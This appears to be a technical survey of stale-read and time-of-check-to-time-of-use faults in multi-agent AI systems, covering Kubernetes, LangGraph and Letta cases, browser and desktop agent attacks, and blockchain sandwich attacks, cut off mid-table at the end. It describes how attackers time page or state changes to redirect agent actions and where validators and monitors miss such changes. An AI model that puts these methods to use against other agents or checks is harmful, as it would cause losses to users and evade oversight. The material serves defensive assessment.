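# Exploitable inconsistencies in multi-agent AI systems with delayed state synchronization

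## Finding where agents act on stale state

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls. When several agents work on the same files, database rows or task lists, each acts on values it read earlier, which another agent may have changed since. A stale read is an outdated value that an agent still relies on, and the staleness window is the time between reading a value and acting on it. To find where stale reads can do damage, a person assessing such a system lists everything the agents share, records which agents read and write each item, measures the window for each reader, and then determines which kind of fault can occur there.

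### Listing the shared state

A first attempt at the list is usually too short. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test, which is whether any agent other than an item's owner can change it. An agent's mailbox belongs on the list because other agents write to it whenever they send a message, but its context window, the text its model works from, does not. In one of the paper's examples, agent A broadcasts a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. C has acted on a stale read even though no file or database was involved.

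Memory stores are the obvious entries on a list of state that can go stale. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) adds the tool registry, the catalogue of tools an agent may call. Operators add, retire and rate-limit tools while agents are running, though the registry is easy to mistake for fixed configuration. Permissions and quotas belong on the list too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a test database that holds an authorization service, a cached copy of its answers and a quota table alongside the main records, because a change in any of these three can make a pending action wrong while the record itself stays the same.

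Another entry is the collection itself, separate from its members. An agent that lists a folder and finds three files has read the number of files in it. Adding a fourth file makes that number stale, even though the first three haven't changed.

The next step is to identify the readers and writers. Stores commonly log writes, but reads are much harder to recover. *S-Bus* (2026), a system that tries to reconstruct them automatically, captured only 26.1% of reads on one workload. Agents also read broadly. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coordinating concurrent agents, describes them searching entire code repositories and listing whole namespaces before settling on a small change. The column of readers will therefore be partly guesswork at first, and it is safer to include too many readers than too few.

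Once the columns are full, an assessor can rule out many rows from the wiring diagram. An agent can act on a value that another has just replaced only if the two run in the same step and one reads something the other writes. Khan applied that condition to sixteen common ways of arranging agents and found six that meet it, including hierarchical teams, swarms and blackboards (a shared surface on which every agent posts). The other ten keep the agents' data apart, run the agents strictly in sequence, or use a merge rule that adds new values to old ones instead of replacing them. Khan then ran the arrangements with three families of models. Each of the six produced a stale read in all 20 runs, and the other ten produced none, regardless of the model.

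### Measuring the window

The window opens when an agent reads a value and often stays open past the next tool call. Lyu and colleagues explain that the value stays unchanged in the agent's context, and the agent treats it as current at every later step until something prompts a fresh read or delivers the change. The window lasts until the last action that depends on that value. Some frameworks shorten it. Letta, for example, lets several agents share a block of memory and includes the block's current text in the model's context at every step. For other frameworks, the assessor needs the timestamps of the read and of the write that depended on it.

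Suppose that other participants write to an item at an average rate λ, at moments independent of each other and of the agent's own schedule. The number of writes in a window of length w then follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of no write at all is e^(-λw), so the chance of at least one is 1 - e^(-λw). At one write a minute it comes out like this:

| Staleness window | Chance that another write lands inside it |
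| --- | --- |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.02% |
| 1 second | 1.7% |
| 10 seconds | 15% |
| 60 seconds | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 99% |

A short database transaction is in the top row. Agents are further down because model inference takes seconds to minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. A design with no protection can work for years with ordinary programs and then start failing as soon as agents take over the same work.

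Reading more items raises an agent's risk of acting on stale state as much as thinking longer before acting does, because the items' write rates add up. If an agent reads twenty files that are each rewritten once an hour on average, one of them changes every three minutes on average, and the chance of at least one change in a 60-second window is 28%.

The independence assumption makes the system look safer than it is, because agents that start work on the same incident tend to write in the same few minutes. A rate averaged over a day will be far too low for those minutes, so λ should come from logs of actual concurrent runs. The formula also assumes no adversary. Someone who can see or guess when an agent reads can time a write to land inside the window, and the chance of acting on stale state then depends little on λ.

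Zheng and colleagues tested both situations. In their timed tests, writers arrive at random as in the formula, while the agents think for a fixed 0.05 or 0.3 seconds, which is short for real inference. In their controlled tests, the competing write always fires in the gap, and 45.5% of unguarded writes were unsafe. That percentage depends on the benchmark's mix of cases, since five of its eleven conditions are hazardous and every hazardous case produced an unsafe write when there was no guard.

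The other six conditions did no harm, which points to a limit of the formula. It counts every change, whether or not the change causes damage. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that it read at version 17. If an audit entry moves the snapshot to version 18, it is still fit for promotion, but if a failed validation does so, promoting it is a mistake. If each write independently has probability q of mattering to the pending action, qλ can replace λ in the formula. With q at one in ten, the 63% for a one-minute window falls to about 10%.

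### A trace in which both agents were right

Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure on a live Kubernetes cluster that shows what the inventory has to catch. Kubernetes is a system for running and managing many copies of programs. A Kubernetes deployment specifies a program's packaged version (its image) and the number of copies to run. A faulty rollout had left some deployments on a wrong image, and Agent A had to find and restore all of them. Agent B had the unrelated job of preparing a canary release for a service named geo. The canary would be a trial deployment that copied geo's current image and would later take a small share of live traffic.

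| Time | Step | Cluster afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments and finds three on the wrong image, geo among them | Three bad |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | Three bad |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary from the image it read | Four bad |
| 8.2 s | A restores the three deployments on its list | Canary still bad |

Both agents then reported success. The canary had no running copies yet, so it would have raised no alarm until the release window, when live traffic would have gone to the bad image.

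The usual standard of correctness for concurrent work is serializability, which requires the result to match what the participants would have produced by acting one at a time in some order. Here there are only two orders to check. If A had run first, B would have copied a repaired image. If B had run first, A's search would have found the canary as a fourth bad deployment. Either order would have left the canary on the good image, but the actual run did not.

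The same conclusion follows from the reads alone. A's list lacks the canary, so A must come before B in any matching serial order. B read the unrepaired image, so B must come before A. No order satisfies both, because each agent read something that the other then changed.

B's read was still current when B used it. Nobody changed geo's image between 4.5 and 6.1 seconds, so a check when B created the canary would have passed. A's list of deployments, however, was out of date by the time A acted on it, because B had created the canary in between. Creating the canary changed none of the three deployments A then repaired, so comparing their version numbers would not have revealed the fault either. The fault is visible only if the inventory records that A read the set of deployments and that B added to it.

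Lyu and colleagues maintain that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems slightly too strong, because A's closing check did list the new canary, which A judged to be outside the incident. An agent that compared the canary's image with the correct one would have caught the problem. Even so, catching it would have depended on lucky timing, because the canary would not have been listed if A had finished the check before B created it.

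A common precaution is to give each agent its own files to write. Claude Code's agent teams, for example, prompt agents to work on separate sets of files. The two agents on the cluster failed even though they followed this rule, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. As Lyu and colleagues put it, "Partitioning constrains writes; the bug is in reads." Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure in ordinary code. One agent reads a utility module and writes a new program that calls one of its functions, while a second agent renames that function in the module. The agents write to different files, but the program no longer runs. Separate files stop agents from overwriting each other. To prevent these two failures, the division would also have to cover what each agent reads, and agents that must not read each other's work can hardly cooperate on it.

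### Naming the anomaly

The name of a fault matters because different protections cover different faults. The term "lost update" comes from database research, and the other five names come from Khan's catalogue.

In a *lost update*, two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug elsewhere, and each writes the whole file back. The later write erases the earlier agent's change, and neither agent gets an error. *S-Bus* specifies precisely that both agents read version v and commit expecting v to still be current, with no fresh read after the first commit.

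*Stale generation* needs no overwriting. Agent i reads an item, agent j writes a different value to it, and then agent i commits work based on the old value:

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

In Khan's example of a travel system, a flight agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the flight agent books the 14th. On the cluster, agent A fits this pattern if the set of deployments counts as an item, but agent B does not, because A made its repair after B had written.

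A *phantom tool* is a tool that an agent plans to call but that disappears from the registry before the call goes out. For example, an administrator might withdraw the refund tool while an agent is drafting a refund. Guards on stored values do not prevent this. In 700 scripted runs, Khan found that one such guard, snapshot isolation, reduced stale generation from 20.7% to zero but left phantom tools at 21.1%, because it covered only the memory, not the registry.

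In a *causal cascade*, an executor reads a planner's plan and acts on it, a supervisor then withdraws the plan, and the executor's result stays in place. Khan ran this workload with three models, 200 sessions each. The supervisor never withdrew a plan with Claude Haiku 4.5, but did so in 15.5% of sessions with GPT-4o mini and 44.5% with Llama 3.2. An unguarded system kept the executor's result in all 120 sessions with a withdrawal. The workload's design guarantees this, so the useful finding is how much the withdrawal rate varied between models. The cascade is worse than its database equivalent when the executor has sent an email or a payment, because nobody can roll those back.

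*Tool-effect reordering* can happen inside a single agent, when the agent issues actions in a deliberate order and the runtime completes them in a different one. For example, a site might open to visitors before its database exists. Any other agent that reads the state before the remaining actions finish sees a state that nobody intended.

The last of the five, *split view*, requires more than one copy of the data. Two agents read the same item at the same moment, one from the main copy and one from a copy that lags behind, and get different values. This is the most literal form of delayed synchronization, but it has the least evidence. Khan's model of agents has a single store, so it doesn't cover split view, and none of the experiments measures how often split view occurs.

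### How often the anomalies appear

Khan's pilot measured stale generation in three small workloads of 100 sessions each, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in the AutoGen framework. In the first workload, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes, and stale generation occurred in 100% of sessions. In the second, a planner finishes writing before an executor reads, and the rate was 1%. The third is a support pipeline in which a reporter files a ticket, a triager sets its priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a resolution. Its rate was 35% and depended on how the model happened to order its tool calls. Khan says the two extremes were engineered and that the turn-taking guaranteed the 100%. A repeat without protection gave rates of 100%, 0% and 33%.

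Those numbers show that the detector can tell different designs apart, but not how common the problem is. Six further scenarios are a somewhat better guide to that. Khan modelled them on the public example templates of two popular frameworks, without aiming for a particular result. Five used tools that keep no shared state, and stale generation appeared in none of their 500 sessions. The sixth gave a planner, an executor and a monitor a shared workspace, and stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions. Khan concedes that part of this contrast is true by definition, since without shared state there is nothing to go stale. Still, the sixth scenario shows that an ordinary, documented way of building such a system can produce stale generation.

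The fraction q above is the share of stale reads that change an agent's decision. To measure it, Khan reran decisions with the old value and with the new one, keeping the rest of the context fixed. In the editing workload, 143 stale reads were flagged. The reviewer decided differently in all 43 of its cases, but the editor never did in its 100, where it was writing a definition that did not depend on the earlier text. The engineer decided differently in 18 of 33 cases, since the ticket often carried enough information without the priority. In all of these cases, the agent read an item before anyone had written to it, which is milder than reading a value that has since been replaced. Replaced values were tested only in a controlled test on ticket priorities. The decision changed in 150 of 200 cases, mostly when the old and new values fell on opposite sides of a priority boundary.

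One case from deployed software was an open bug in ByteDance's deer-flow, a widely used agent application, in which a to-do list was visible during a run but vanished at the end. A later step had sent an update with the to-do field empty, and LangGraph, the underlying framework, keeps only the last write by default. Khan reproduced the loss on an unmodified LangGraph, where two to-dos disappeared without an error. Both survived once deer-flow's own merge rule was in place. The overwriting step ran downstream of the one whose work it erased, so this was more a silent loss than a race between two agents. The new merge rule conflicted with another component that declared the same field with a different type, and removing the rule brought the bug back.

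Khan found data loss in Letta that more clearly came from concurrent writes. In each of six rounds, four agents each had to append a step to a plan in a shared memory block. Of the 24 additions, 18 were lost, as you would expect if only one survived each round. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent its own section to write.

LangGraph can also fail visibly. When two steps write to the same field at once and no merge rule exists, the run stops with a fixed error message. Khan found that message in the issues or pull requests of 34 outside projects, which shows that people run into the problem but not how often. The silent variant can't be found with this kind of search because it produces no error message.

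The reordering case concerns LangGraph's standard component for executing tool calls, which starts all the calls from one turn at the same time. Khan gave models a task with five steps that only make sense in order, from creating a database to enabling live traffic. GPT-4o mini issued several calls in one turn in all 30 trials, and the effects landed out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 issued several calls in one turn in 3 of 30 trials, and the effects landed out of order in 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued one call at a time, so it never triggered the fault. The tools were stand-ins with simulated delays, so the 22 out of 30 is weak evidence of how often reordering happens in real deployments. The order never changed when the delays were equal, which shows that uneven tool speed was the cause. An assessor would have trouble finding this fault in a transcript, because LangGraph returns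 results in the order of the calls. The conversation history looked correct in every turn with several calls, including those whose outside effects had happened in the wrong order.

### What the MAST study supports

Published estimates of how much stale state matters overall disagree sharply, and much of the disagreement is over how to interpret one number. In a table of failures they attribute to concurrency, Yang and colleagues include the 36.9% that another study labels "inter-agent misalignment", and they give stale reads and inconsistent state as the root cause. Khan says the study that reported the 36.9% documents reasoning and coordination errors, which are a different class of failure.

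The study is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and its classification goes by the name MAST. Human experts annotated transcripts from popular multi-agent frameworks and arrived at fourteen failure modes. The 36.9% comes from a subset of 210 transcripts. Over the full 1,642 the figure is 32.3%, and it divides among six modes:

| Failure mode | Share of all failures |
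| --- | --- |
| Reasoning does not match action | 13.2% |
| Task derailment | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

None of the six definitions mentions a stale read or a concurrent write. The largest, two fifths of the total, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, which can occur without a second writer. Some overlap is possible, because an agent that starts work before a correction reaches it may look in the transcript like one that ignored it. But even if timing caused every case of ignored input and withheld information, it would account for less than 3% of failures. Lyu and colleagues make a milder version of the same claim when they describe the category as including agents that act on one resource unaware of each other, which the definitions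 don't mention either.

Khan therefore has the stronger argument about what MAST's categories mean. But the MAST study cannot show that concurrency failures are rare, because its annotators were not looking for them and it does not present its list as complete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which sorts failures reported on GitHub into 65 types, found that 63% of the episodes fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. This suggests that MAST leaves out many failures, but it does not show how many of them are due to stale state.

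Khan also ran a stale-generation detector on MAST's public transcripts. It found no instances in the 600 that Khan could convert to a usable format, which puts the rate in such transcripts below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. The other 52% of the public set did not convert. Khan suspects that those systems mostly pass messages and share little state, but has not checked. A stale generation requires one agent to read an item that another later writes, and few of the converted transcripts contain this pattern. The result is therefore strong evidence about conversational systems but very weak evidence about agents that share a repository or a cluster.

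Yang and colleagues limit their claim to systems of that second kind, and their paper contains better evidence for it than the MAST figure. They cite CAID, a coding system that scored 63.3% when its agents worked in isolated copies of a repository and 55.5% when they shared one workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents in a shared workspace lowered the score. Lyu and colleagues report a far worse result, with uncoordinated pairs of agents passing only 13% of trials, but they built the ten pairs of tasks by hand so that the agents would conflict. No comparable figure exists for ordinary deployments; Khan states that the rate in production systems is not established.

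## Checking whether an attacker can use the delay

A low accident rate does not protect a system from an attacker who can choose when to act. Zheng and colleagues tested a common precaution, in which a program rereads a record and confirms that the action is still safe just before writing. When other writers arrived at random, at most 0.2% of these writes were unsafe, because so little time passed between the check and the write. When the experimenters forced a change into that gap every time, 45.5% were unsafe, the same rate as with no check. A real attacker would rarely have such perfect timing, so the true risk usually lies between the two figures, depending on how much the attacker can influence the timing.

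### The precedent in ordinary software

Online shops had this weakness long before agents did. In *ACIDRain* (2017), Warszawski and Bailis tested 12 popular self-hosted e-commerce applications, which ran about two million websites at the time. They analysed logs of database queries, tried out the suspicious cases, and found 22 critical vulnerabilities in 11 of the 12 applications. Nine corrupted stock records, eight let a customer spend a gift voucher beyond its limit, and five let a customer receive goods that were missing from the bill.

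The attacker in this study needs no access to the shop's servers, database or logs, and can trigger the faults by sending several ordinary customer requests at once. Most shops never notice the faults because they have too little traffic for requests to collide. Users had still run into four of the 22 faults by accident and reported them as data corruption, without mentioning security. One user of the Magento platform described a product whose stock had fallen to -14 on a live site.

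Warszawski and Bailis divide the 22 by cause, because the two causes need different repairs. Databases let a program group several operations into a transaction, which succeeds or fails as a unit. The isolation level sets how well the database shields a transaction from concurrent changes by others. Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests arrive together, each to withdraw $99. If both read the balance before either writes a new one, both find it sufficient and $198 leaves the account.

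In five of the 22 vulnerabilities, the application put the check and the write into one transaction, but the database's isolation level was too weak to stop two such transactions from interfering with each other. Four were lost updates. In the fifth, two checkouts could each search for earlier uses of a voucher, find none and record their own. The stale information was which items belonged to a set, as with the canary on the Kubernetes cluster. MySQL, Oracle, PostgreSQL and SAP HANA all allowed the five faults at their default settings. MySQL and PostgreSQL prevented all five at their strictest setting, but Oracle and SAP HANA, which did not offer serializability, still allowed one at theirs.

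The other 17 came from misplaced or missing transaction boundaries. The application either put the check and the write in separate transactions or used no transactions at all. No isolation level prevents this, because the database has no information that the write depends on the check. Magento's code locked the stock record before changing it, a standard precaution, but it had already used an earlier read to check whether enough stock remained.

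Agents are likely to have the boundary problem. An agent usually reads through one tool call and writes through a later one, and these are separate transactions unless the framework keeps a single transaction open across both calls. When they are separate, switching the database to serializability doesn't fix the problem, and the repair has to tie the write to the earlier read.

Warszawski and Bailis triggered the faults on their own test installations rather than on live shops, and added network delay for eight of the 22. Shop owners may have fixed some of the faults themselves, but the researchers thought it unlikely that owners had fixed them all, since no documentation the researchers had seen mentioned the necessary changes. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed seven of the 18 reported vulnerabilities. The developers of Broadleaf, one of the applications, preferred to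 allow concurrent use of a voucher because failed checkouts annoy customers. That choice is defensible if they knew that a customer could cause the double use at will, but it is unclear whether they did.

Flexcoin, a Canadian firm that stored and transferred bitcoins, closed in March 2014 after a thief used this kind of delay to take 896 of them, worth about $600,000 according to DW's *Flexcoin falls to hacker heist* (2014). The company's statement said that the attacker had sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests and overdrawn accounts before the system updated their balances. The attacker needed only a newly created username to get in, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin in Fresh Crisis as $600,000 Hack Forces Flexcoin Bank Closure*. The coins that Flexcoin kept offline were safe and the company undertook to return them, so Warszawski and Bailis overstate the loss when they write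 that all users lost their coins.

The login and permission systems had worked. Hacking Distributed's *NoSQL Meets Bitcoin and Brings Down Two Exchanges* (2014) points out that the attacker broke none of the site's rules, so an ordinary security audit can miss such a fault. Its explanation of the code, which blames a database without proper transactions, is reconstructed from Flexcoin's statement. A second exchange, Poloniex, had the same bug but survived it.

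### Tasks that contain a gap

Security researchers call this pattern "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if it had not. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, the first benchmark for this pattern in language-model agents. It keeps 66 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents work with simulated bank, travel, Slack and office accounts. It excludes tasks that test prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads) and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since a check and a later use need at least two.

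Lilienthal and Hong read AgentDojo's reference sequence of tool calls for each of the 66 tasks. They labelled a task as potentially vulnerable if an early call read a resource, a later call assumed that the resource was unchanged, and a change could make that assumption false. They gave 56 of the 66 tasks this label. The count measures how common it is to check and then act in everyday office work. It is not an attack success rate, because nobody changed anything between the calls. The labels also leave out who could make such a change and what they would gain, so an outdated calendar counts the same as an outdated payment instruction.

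Lilienthal and Hong then tried three countermeasures, using GPT-4o as the main model. One was prompt rewriting, in which a model rewords the user's request so that the agent is more likely to check again or to act in a single step. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, though no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suspect the tasks were too explicit to leave the planner much choice.

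With state integrity monitoring, GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and marks pairs of tools that could form a check and a use. A monitor then halts the agent when a marked pair appears. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and only 14% of the vulnerable plans the agent produced. When Lilienthal and Hong labelled the tasks by hand, they could see the user's request and the agent's plan, which the tool descriptions don't include.

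Tool fusing replaces a marked pair with one tool that performs both steps without going back to the model in between. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, by far the clearest gain of the three. But it works only on pairs the monitor has marked, and the monitor misses most of the pairs it should mark. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tool atomic, meaning indivisible, but another writer could still act during the remaining gap unless the store prevents it.

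With all three in place, they report that the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with their hand labels, which mark 55 of 66 plans (83%) as vulnerable, and they do not explain how they calculated it. A monitor that catches 14% of those 55 plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66, so the figure may cover only the runs that the monitor flagged. If so, the improvement applies only to the small share of vulnerable plans that the monitor catches. Even if the 12% covers all runs, the drop is from about eight tasks to five.

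There is little other research to compare with this. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only *Mind the Gap* and a study of browser agents in its TOCTOU category.

### Pages that change while an agent plans

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, ran the kind of test that TOCTOU-Bench lacks. They gave ten open-source agents tasks on web pages that changed while the agents were planning. Their definition of a vulnerability compares the page at two moments. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent looks at it and s_u its state when the agent's action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. A vulnerability occurs when

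s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second condition excludes harmless changes. Even a large change to a page is harmless if the agent's action still applies to its intended target. A harmful change can occur on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load late and cover part of the area an agent means to click. The agent then clicks where it planned to, but the click opens the advertisement.

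Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of page change. Elements can appear or move, as on the Forbes page. Values can change while the page looks much the same, as when a ticket's price rises above the user's limit but the purchase button stays in the same place. Time limits can also expire, such as the one on a one-time password. The formal condition fits moving elements best. To apply it to the ticket, you have to count the price as part of what "buy" refers to. The condition fits an expired password even less well, since the agent submits the password to the same form as before and the server rejects it, causing one failed login or an endless series of them.

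The ten agents faced 14 cases, nine on pages built for the purpose and five on real websites:

| Page change | Cases | Agents that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elements appear or move | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Values change | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| A time limit runs out | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The seven agents that click at screen coordinates failed every case. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood moving elements because they select an element by its identity in the page's structure. If that element disappears, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. Selecting by identity does not protect an agent when the button is still the right one but its price is now wrong.

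These results are so uniform partly because of how the cases work. The changes on the purpose-built pages follow a fixed schedule, and the real websites had no attacker. In two of the real-website cases, the agent had to report a share price or the price of bitcoin, and it failed if the price had moved by the time it answered. Any agent that needs several seconds per step will eventually fail that test. The study therefore gives good evidence that these agents don't check the page again before acting, but not that hostile pages are common or profitable. Jiang and colleagues deliberately did not score later harm, since it depends on what an attacker does next.

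### Validation just before execution

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence called pre-execution validation. While the agent plans, monitors in the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout. Immediately before the agent acts, a validator checks the record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this defence to one framework, OpenAI's sample application for computer-using agents, which had previously failed all 14 cases. They then ran each case ten times, and no run failed. For comparison, they also tried adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions, but it made no measurable difference.

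The validator added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning. It leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, because browsers offer no way to perform both as one indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues estimate the remaining risk with a simple model. If planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length r, and the remaining gap has length w, an attacker who has to guess the moment succeeds with probability at most w/r, provided w is smaller than r. For a 0.13-second gap and a five-second range, this upper bound is 2.6%. Two simulated attack strategies succeeded 2 and 3 times in 1,000 trials. These rates are per attempt, so an attack on a page that many agents visit would still occasionally succeed. They also depend on the attacker being unable to see when the agent finishes planning.

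False alarms may well be a bigger problem than the added time. The validator cancels an action after any change that the monitors record, and ordinary pages change constantly as advertisements and widgets refresh. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but give no false-alarm rate, and a validator that cancelled every action would also have prevented every failure. In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, a guard that compared version numbers blocked 80% of writes in cases where the concurrent change was harmless. Cancelling actions can also help an attacker. One goal in Jiang and colleagues' threat model is to stop the agent from completing its task, and a page that kept changing could do that by making the validator cancel the agent's actions repeatedly.

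A validator also misses changes it does not monitor. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested a similar defence for agents that control a whole desktop using screenshots. The defence checks whether the screen or the list of open windows has changed since the agent looked. It stopped all 180 attacks that changed the screen or the windows, with no false alarms, but almost none of those that altered a web page without a visible change. Zheng and colleagues found the same limit in a database. Their guard checks a list of safety conditions at each database write, but in every trial it missed all five hazards they tested outside that list, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use.

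Jiang and colleagues want browsers to accept an action together with a condition, and to carry out the action only if the condition still holds. This could remove the remaining gap for supported actions, but someone would still need to choose the right condition.

### From a possible attack to a loss

An attacker profits from a stale read only if several things are true at once. The agent must act on an earlier check, the attacker must be able to change the relevant state in between, and the resulting action must be worth something to the attacker before anyone reverses it. The published cases get to very different points along that path:

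| Case | What the attacker must control | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexcoin | An ordinary user account | Theft of about $600,000 |
| Warszawski and Bailis | Customer requests to a shop | Broken stock, voucher and cart rules on test shops |
| Lilienthal and Hong | Any means of changing a resource between two tool calls | Hand-applied labels; no attack |
| Jiang and colleagues | A website that the agent visits | Wrong targets and outdated values, mostly on test pages |
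| Xu | A program in the user's own desktop session | Redirected clicks on a test machine |

Xu's attacker starts with the most access. It is an ordinary program running in the user's session, without administrator rights. Such a program can often read or delete the user's files without the agent's help, so the agent adds less to its power than the results suggest. Xu describes the vulnerability as independent of the model. This holds best for hidden changes to a web page, which worked in at least 91% of attempts against each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus. A false window that filled the screen redirected two thirds of Claude's clicks and all of the other two models' clicks, but smaller windows never redirected Claude's. The third class of attack always worked against Claude and never against Qwen, which Xu attributes to a detail of the attacker's set-up rather than to caution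 by Qwen.

Controlling a website is much easier, since agents routinely open search results and advertisements. Some of the harm doesn't require a race, though. A dishonest shop can show one price and charge another however fast the customer's agent is. The delay matters more when the agent's own check is the user's main protection, as when the user tells it to buy only below a certain price.

The fault has also appeared in agent software that people use. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125139 Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a case in the agent program OpenClaw, rates the risk as low and lists no public exploit.

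Assessors can usefully compare a system with Flexcoin, where the attacker had no special access and the stale value was a balance. A shared budget or quota that many requests can draw on deserves attention even if no one has seen it fail. Stale reads can usually wait if they only affect a draft that a person will review before publication.

### When agents change the state for each other

In the browser and desktop studies, a single agent works in an environment that someone else controls. When several agents share state, each is part of the others' environment. Jiang and colleagues' condition applies directly to this setting because it doesn't depend on who changed the state or why. One of their real-world cases comes close to it, since it makes no difference to an agent whether another editor is a person or a program. The agent had to enter a value in a Google Sheets document that several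 users were editing at once, and all ten agents failed.

The best evidence for cases with many participants comes from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), which tests a system for checking permissions when agents work concurrently. In its heaviest test, the system received 256 transfer requests against a team budget with room for 50. About 80 went through when the system checked each transfer separately, 60% more than the budget allowed, compared with exactly 50 when it coordinated the checks. A smaller test used two transfers from different accounts, so neither overwrote anything the other had written. They conflicted only through the shared team budget, and each had passed its own budget check.

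Nobody attacked the budget in these tests. The overspending came from transfers that were each permissible alone, as in Flexcoin's case, and the same thing could happen by accident among well-behaved agents. An attacker could exceed the budget with only the permissions those transfers already had. Potential attackers therefore include both agents with direct write access and outsiders who can cause writes through requests the agents carry out.

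The success rates from the browser study do not apply to shared workspaces. The owner of a web page can tell when an agent has loaded it and decides what the page does next, but an agent in a shared workspace usually has no such control over the others. It may have better information, though. The browser validator's low failure rate depends on the attacker having to guess when planning ends, whereas an attacker in a shared workspace may be able to read what another agent is about to do in a task list or message channel. The attacker can then act first, which is the basis of front-running on blockchains.

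Validation also gets harder with many agents. The browser monitors watch one page, but an agent in a shared repository may depend on dozens of files and on records in other systems. If it cancels its work whenever any of them changes, a busy team's edits will keep interrupting it. The tests with shared budgets show that concurrent requests can exceed a limit, but none of these studies shows a language-model agent deliberately exploiting another agent's stale read for gain.

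## Checking whether acting first pays: front-running on blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. It executes transactions one after another in a single agreed order, so serializability holds by design. Front-running, which means acting ahead of someone whose intended action one has seen or predicted, is still common on public blockchains, where anyone can read what others are about to do. Serializability guarantees that a result fits some order of events, but it doesn't restrict who picks the order or who gains from it, so a trader can lose money to a front-runner even when the system has no concurrency fault.

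### How a transaction gets its place

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. A user who wants to trade signs a transaction and broadcasts it. The transaction waits in the mempool, a pool of pending transactions that the network's computers pass to each other, until a block includes it. A new block appears every 12 seconds, and its transactions run in the order the block lists them. The wait is long enough for a program to read the transaction, work out its effect and respond.

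Senders bid for position in a block with their fees. Ethereum measures computation in gas, and each sender names a price per unit. The fee is the gas used multiplied by that price, so whoever assembles the block usually earns more by putting high bids first. Miners assembled blocks until September 2022. Now specialised builders assemble most blocks and pay validators, who approve blocks, to choose theirs.

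Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) reports that two builders produce nearly 80% of blocks. On 1 October 2024, a day the paper analyses closely, a transaction's arrival time did not help to predict its place in the block, but its fee did, as did whether it involved an exchange or a builder.

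Order matters so much because of automated market makers. These are exchanges in which a smart contract holds reserves of two assets and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. A common formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant. If the contract holds x ETH (Ethereum's currency) and y tokens, a buyer who pays q ETH receives, before fees,

y × q / (x + q)

tokens. Each purchase raises x and lowers y, so the next buyer pays more. Two people who send identical orders at the same moment get different amounts, and the only reason is that one of them went first.

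Traders usually attach a slippage limit, which is the worst price they will accept. The contract checks the limit during execution and cancels the trade if the price is worse. This is the conditional action that Jiang and colleagues want browsers to support, and it leaves no gap between check and use. The limit only caps the loss, because a front-runner can still take the difference between the price the trader saw and the limit.

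### A sandwich attack in three trades

On 10 May 2025, a trader sent 0.83 ETH to Uniswap V2, an automated market maker, to buy a token called RATO. An attacker bought RATO just before this order and sold it just after, which is known as a sandwich attack. Mizrach and Yoshida give the three trades:

| Place in block | Who | Paid | Received | ETH per billion RATO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Attacker | 1.586925 ETH | 319.50 million RATO | 4.967 |
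| 11 | Trader | 0.830000 ETH | 157.36 million RATO | 5.275 |
| 12 | Attacker | 319.50 million RATO | 1.641604 ETH | 5.138 |

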